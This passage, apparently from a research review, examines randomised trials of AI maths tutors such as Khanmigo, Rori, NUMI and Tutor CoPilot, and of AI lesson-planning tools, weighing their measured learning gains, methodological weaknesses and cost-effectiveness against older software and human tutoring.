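Even ranking the programmes by cost-effectiveness needs care. The Nigerian programme comes out at 3.2 years of schooling per $100. *The Importance of Management Support for Teacher-led Targeted Instruction in Ghana*, from Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), gives 0.56 years per $100 for a programme in which teachers group pupils by what they can already do. But IPA's figure includes the cost of government employees' time, and pupils in the Ghanaian programme still had their gains two years after it ended. None of the three AI trials has reported test results from months after pupils stopped using the tool.

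### What has happened since

No independent team has yet reported repeating any of the three trials. In a World Bank review named after the Nigerian paper, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, San Martin and Sajid (2025) reran the paper's code on a new computer and reproduced every table and figure. That rules out many kinds of mistake, but it can't make up for the missing pupils. Outsiders can't do the same check for Sierra Leone, because the final entry in the AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists the data as unavailable, even on request. Google has started a series of similar trials in other countries.

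Rori has had a second pilot, planned for February to May 2025. AEA RCT Registry's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024) describes a pilot with about 2,500 pupils in 17 schools, including government schools and low-cost private schools outside the Rising network, using questions from an established international maths test. The researchers wanted to know whether Rori works without the close supervision of the first trial, when staff made frequent monitoring visits. They calculated that the pilot could reliably detect only an effect of 0.49 SD or more, so it might well have missed an effect the size of the first trial's 0.36 SD.

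The entry contains no results. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* reports that the pilot showed the approach is feasible, but gives no figure for learning. J-PAL is now supporting a much larger trial, with 45 schools, about 8,100 pupils and random assignment by class, which should give a far more reliable estimate of how much an hour of Rori a week adds to learning in ordinary Ghanaian schools. The only comparison mentioned in the plan is between pupils with and without Rori, so the trial probably won't show how much of any gain comes from the chat.

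## Learning gains found in American and English schools

Trials in American and English schools have found much smaller gains than trials in West Africa. Oreopoulos and Low ran the longest trial of an AI tutor in American schools, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, during 2024–25 and 2025–26. They estimate that assigning a grade of pupils to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year.

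### Remedial maths with Khanmigo

The district gives its pupils a standardised maths test called MAP three times a year. Low scorers in grades 6 to 8 (aged about 11 to 14) attend remedial sessions in groups of four to eight, scheduled for 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. This gave 53 clusters, 28 with the program and 25 without.

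Khan Academy's software used each pupil's latest MAP scores to set exercises at the right level. Pupils could open Khanmigo in a chat window beside the exercise. Khan Academy had configured Khanmigo to offer hints and ask questions without giving answers.

Control pupils had their usual remedial sessions. These used no software in four schools, only software in another four, and a mix of software, worksheets and small-group teaching in ten. The most common program was Waggle, and some schools used IXL, Zearn or DeltaMath. None of these programs had a chatbot. The trial therefore measures what Khan Academy with Khanmigo adds to ordinary American remedial teaching, which is a harder comparison than a classroom without computers.

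Attendance was 94% in both groups, so pupils with Khanmigo did not get more maths time than the others. This avoids a weakness of the trials in Nigeria and Ghana, where the AI groups also had extra hours of the subject.

The researchers left two schools out of the results. In one, staff moved pupils between grades against the random assignment. The other had too few staff to run remedial sessions, and the researchers excluded it from both years, although they had registered a plan to exclude it only from the second. Dropping schools after random assignment is normally a warning sign, but here it probably did little harm. When the researchers estimated which pupils the first school should have placed in remedial maths and added that school back, the effect per term rose only from 0.040 to 0.043 SD.

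### The results by year

| | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of assignment over a school year | 0.02 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.06 SD |
| 95% confidence interval | −0.05 to 0.09 | 0.00 to 0.17 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Implied effect on participants | 0.02 SD | 0.14 SD | 0.09 SD |

In the range of 0.06 to 0.08 SD, the lower figure is the average for both years and the higher is the result for the better year. Either figure counts as one month of progress on the EEF's scale. The main registered estimate, which measures growth within a single term, is 0.04 SD and is borderline statistically significant.

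The second year looks better partly because pupils practised more. Assigned pupils averaged 5.7 hours on Khan Academy in the first year and 10.8 in the second. But the difference between the two years' effects could easily be chance (p = 0.61), and terms with more practice didn't always have larger effects. The winter term of 2026 had nearly the most practice of any term but one of the smaller effects.

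The 0.14 SD figure is for pupils who took part throughout the second year. The sample includes pupils who had left remedial maths, so assigned pupils spent on average only 61% of the year's terms in the sessions, and dividing 0.08 by roughly 0.6 gives 0.14. The true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 0.28 SD.

The trial lasted two years but gives little evidence about the effect of two years with the tutor, because many pupils moved in or out of the program when they changed grade. Among the 1,030 pupils with usable scores for this analysis, those who got Khanmigo for the first time in the second year gained 0.22 SD more than pupils who never had it, while those in their second year with it gained only 0.09 SD more. The novelty may have worn off, or the pupils still in remedial maths after a year may have been the ones the tutor helped least. The difference may also be noise, given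 how few pupils there were.

Results from Tennessee's own annual test, which should be a better measure of pupils' general progress in maths, are not yet available. The second year's results will matter most, since the first-year effect on MAP was close to zero. We could conclude little from a disappointing state test result unless it was clearly worse than the MAP result, because the trial can't measure either effect very precisely.

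### How pupils used the tutor

Oreopoulos and Low matched Khanmigo messages from the second year to the exercise records of 563 pupils in 16 schools. Of these pupils, 96% messaged the tutor at least once, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised. The median was 17% for exercise sessions in which the pupil made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful.

| What pupils sent | Share of messages |
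|---|---|
| A number or short phrase answering Khanmigo's question | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a bare yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The first row is hard to interpret because a pupil who types "48" may be making as little effort as possible or may be answering the tutor's question exactly as intended. Pupils rarely started a conversation after a mistake. When they did, they typically sent three messages, and the average was six and a half, so these conversations weren't always trivial.

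On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged the tutor. Khan Academy's leadership has since described Khanmigo as "a non-event" for most students and has redesigned it to start helping during practice without waiting for a pupil to ask.

American children with access to the literacy platform barely practised on it. In Tennessee, supervised sessions got pupils to practise for about 30 minutes a week, but most of them still ignored the tutor.

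### Why the researchers doubt that the AI caused the gain

Everyone in the assigned grades got the exercises and the tutor together, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Oreopoulos and Low think the exercises accounted for most of the effect, and give several reasons.

Khan Academy produced similar gains without a chatbot. The non-randomised study of more than 200,000 pupils put the gain at 0.0047 SD per hour of practice. The gain in the Khanmigo trial works out at 0.0072 SD per hour, about 50% more, but with a margin of error of roughly 0.008 either way. At the older study's rate, the 10.8 hours of practice in the trial's second year would have produced 0.05 SD, compared with the 0.08 measured in the trial. The remaining 0.03 could come from the AI, the close supervision or chance. The comparison is loose because many of the trial's control pupils were using other software.

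Another is that assigned pupils who mastered more skills improved more, while those who chatted more did not, once the researchers adjusted for the number of skills mastered. This is weak evidence, because any benefit from Khanmigo should come from helping pupils master skills, and adjusting for mastery would remove that benefit. Pupils who are stuck may also chat more, which would make the tutor look worse than it is.

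The low use of the tutor is much more convincing evidence. If pupils send no message in five out of six sessions with a mistake, it is hard to see how the conversations could account for most of the gain. Khanmigo may still help the pupils who do talk to it, with their benefit too diluted to show in the average.

The trial didn't test whether Khanmigo itself added any benefit, because no grades used the same exercises with it switched off. Barshay's (2026) summary of the result as no extra benefit from the AI, in the Hechinger Report column *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, is therefore a reasonable guess rather than a finding.

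### A tutor that starts the conversation

A second experiment in the same district did make that comparison, on a different platform. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, tested NUMI, software they had built for research. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8 used it for one class period in March 2026, and about a week later they took a short test without it. (This is probably the trial of maths practice in 20 schools that the SCALE team counted in its November update.)

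When pupils logged in, the software randomly decided three things about each of them:

- whether they had an AI tutor
- whether they had to get three questions in a row right before moving on
- which of two topics they practised

All pupils got the same videos and exercises. After a mistake, pupils without AI saw a worked solution. For pupils with AI, the tutor automatically opened a step-by-step walkthrough after the first mistake and appeared again after some later ones. Pupils could also ask for help getting started, which gave them a choice between a sensible first step and a common misconception.

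Among pupils who needed three correct answers in a row, those with AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake, and needed about one fewer attempt to get back to a correct answer. But this took them nearly three minutes longer, which left less time for the harder second exercise in a lesson of about 50 minutes.

The test had four questions, two on the topic the pupil had practised and two on the other. Among pupils who needed three in a row, 40.2% of those with AI correctly answered the question matching the first exercise, against 37.0% of those without. The two groups did not differ on the corresponding question from the unpractised topic, which suggests that the pupils with AI were not simply stronger at maths. The gain of 3.1 percentage points is about as big as the gain from practising the topic at all (4.3 points), but it is small in absolute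 terms and could be due to chance (p = 0.065).

That result is also the most favourable of several. AI made no clear difference a week later for pupils who could move on freely. Across both exercises, Oreopoulos and colleagues found that combining AI with the three-in-a-row rule had at most a mildly positive effect, and the estimate was imprecise.

The rule's effects illustrate why practice records are a poor measure of learning. Without AI, the rule raised the share of pupils who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points but did not improve scores on the test a week later.

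NUMI's automatic walkthroughs plausibly explain why pupils used its tutor more than Khanmigo. In a single lesson, pupils with AI and the three-in-a-row rule went through 2.3 walkthroughs on average, and 42% typed at least one substantive message about maths. But the experiment didn't compare automatic help with optional help, so it can't show that starting the conversation for pupils caused the higher use. Chalkbeat, an education news site, adds that pupils spend most of their time outside such tightly controlled settings.

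A longer trial is under way in the same district. The registry entry for *NUMI* describes weekly exercises in grades 4 to 9 during 2026–27, in which every pupil has to get three answers in a row right. The software assigns pupils within each class to versions with different AI features. If pupils keep using it, the trial should give a much better estimate of what an AI tutor adds to practice software over a school year.

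### Middle school pupils and college students

*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) contrasts two studies by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In one, middle school pupils in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor that can talk aloud and draw on a shared whiteboard. Pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. In the other, a university gave an AI assistant to the classes of 15 professors chosen at random from 30, and students' engagement and grades fell. This seems to be the trial with 2,379 undergraduates.

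Only the college study was randomised, so together these results don't show that AI tutors help children but harm college students. The Goblins study compared more active users with less active ones, so it has the same problem as the early Khan Academy studies. The organisation that commissioned it hopes to pay for a randomised trial.

Half of the 6,000 pupils reached the Goblins threshold of two problems a week. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, the amount many other programs recommend, so much of the apparent improvement on the 5 percent problem comes from setting a lower threshold. Liu thinks pupils also liked talking to a cartoon version of their own teacher, which could speak Spanish and six other languages. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils may take a teacher's assignment more seriously than a program's.

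The college result is a reason to be cautious about generalising from the Khanmigo trial, whose pupils practised in supervised sessions with a tutor that withheld answers. Students who can use an assistant whenever they like may behave quite differently, so neither result is a safe guide to how teenagers would use an AI tutor at home.

### AI against a human teacher in England

In England, the main trials of AI tutors in schools are Eedi's, in which a human tutor checked every message. A smaller experiment, reported in Ennion's (2025) *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, let pupils use an AI tutor without a human checking its messages. In it, 150 students aged 16 to 18 at a sixth-form college worked through eight maths questions that were meant to be too hard for them. The experiment randomly assigned each student to a human teacher, a simplified version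 of Khanmigo or the internet for help.

The results appeared in the *British Journal of Educational Technology*, and the Chinese newspaper 中国科学报 summarises them in *AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师* (2026). Students with the human teacher solved the most problems. The AI group reported trying harder in the second half than the teacher group did. Afterwards, 19.2% of the AI group said they felt stressed, compared with 5.8% of the teacher group and 32% of the internet group.

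The experiment is too small to support firm conclusions about stress. The percentages fit groups of 52, 52 and 50 students, which would mean that 10 students with the AI and three with the teacher felt stressed. More importantly, nobody tested what the students could do later without help, so the result doesn't show that they learn less from an AI tutor, although that may well be true.

### Helping tutors do better

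Tutor CoPilot is for human tutors. When a pupil makes a mistake, it suggests how the tutor might respond, based on strategies from experienced teachers, and the tutor decides what to say.

J-PAL's *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States* describes a trial with 783 tutors and 1,013 pupils in grades 3 to 6 (aged about 8 to 12). The pupils were behind in maths and attended nine schools in a mostly low-income district. Their tutors worked online through a company called FEV Tutor and were randomly assigned to work with or without Tutor CoPilot.

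Pupils whose tutors had the AI tool were 4 percentage points more likely to master the topic of a session. According to the National Student Support Accelerator, a tutoring research programme at Stanford, the gain was 9 percentage points for pupils of less-skilled tutors. The tool may help weaker tutors more because it gives them advice that good tutors already follow. Oreopoulos and colleagues report that tutors with the tool asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers.

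Gains of 4 and 9 percentage points are about 0.08 and 0.18 SD if around half of pupils would master a topic without the tool. These gains are on top of what a human tutor already achieves, and the tool costs about $20 per tutor a year. A one-page summary by the National Student Support Accelerator reports that pupils were 10 percent more likely to pass the session's assessments. That is a relative increase, so it can't be compared directly with the 4-point gain.

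The main weakness is that pupils took the test as part of the tutoring session, on the topic they had just covered. Pupils tutored through Eedi also did well on questions like that, but the tutoring did not raise their scores on a broad test. Tutor CoPilot probably makes tutoring sessions better, but it is unclear how much of the gain would still show up at the end of the year. A district that already gives every pupil a standardised test could check this at little cost.

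### Planning lessons faster

Most teachers who use AI use it away from pupils, for instance to plan lessons. Two English trials have studied AI for lesson planning. One involved 464 teachers in 108 schools and tested Aila, a planning assistant from Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free teaching materials. An earlier EEF trial gave secondary science teachers ChatGPT and a guide to using it. These teachers spent 31% less time on planning, saving about 25 minutes a week.

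Neither trial measured what pupils learned, which was probably sensible. A science teacher might have 150 pupils, so 25 minutes a week is 10 seconds each. Even if teachers spent all of that time on their pupils, the effect would be far too small to detect. Under the assumptions of Harvard's Eedi trial, a trial that randomised 108 whole schools and tested pupils would reliably detect only effects of about 0.15 SD or larger.

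The results can therefore support a claim that AI reduces teachers' workload, which a head teacher may think is reason enough to buy it. They can't show that it improves pupils' learning, though companies and ministers may be tempted to claim this, and they can't rule out harm. For example, a teacher who edits a finished plan for a lesson on forces may not think about which ideas pupils will get wrong, as they might when planning from scratch. Reviewers' comparisons of the quality of the materials don't show how well the teacher taught with them.

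To find out, researchers could use a test that pupils take anyway, so the only extra cost would be recruiting more schools. They would need several hundred. A cheaper step would be to record some lessons from each group and have them judged by observers who don't know which teachers used AI.

### Compared with older software and human tutors

| Program | Control group | Effect on a broad maths test |
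|---|---|---|
| Khan Academy with Khanmigo, per school year | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | 0.06 SD (0.08 in the second year) |
| Eedi's AI tutors, ten weeks | The same platform without a tutor | About zero |
| Maths-Whizz, one year, no AI tutor | Usual lessons | 0.08 SD |
| Older maths practice software | Varies | 0.05 to 0.20 SD |
| Human tutoring, various subjects | Varies | About 0.3 SD |

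The Khanmigo result is at the lower end of the range for older software. The comparison is slightly unfair, because many control pupils in the Khanmigo trial also had practice software, such as Waggle, whereas some of the older trials compared software with ordinary lessons. If that software helped the control pupils, Khan Academy with Khanmigo would show a larger effect against a class that had none. Still, no trial in American or English schools has yet shown that adding a chatbot to practice software raises scores on a broad test.

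Human tutoring has a much larger effect but costs far more. The Khanmigo licence costs about $15 per pupil a year. At the average effect of 0.06 SD, that is $25 for each 0.10 SD. If human tutoring costs $3,000 per pupil and achieves 0.3 SD, each 0.10 SD costs $1,000. The $15 excludes staff, because the district was already paying adults to run the remedial sessions. The researchers also gave schools support that an ordinary customer might not get.

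But a school can't get the effect of a tutor by spending more on licences. At 0.0072 SD an hour, a pupil would need about 42 hours of practice a year to gain 0.3 SD, almost four times the average in the trial's second year. That assumes pupils learn as much in the fortieth hour as in the tenth, and that teenagers who are already behind in maths will practise that much.
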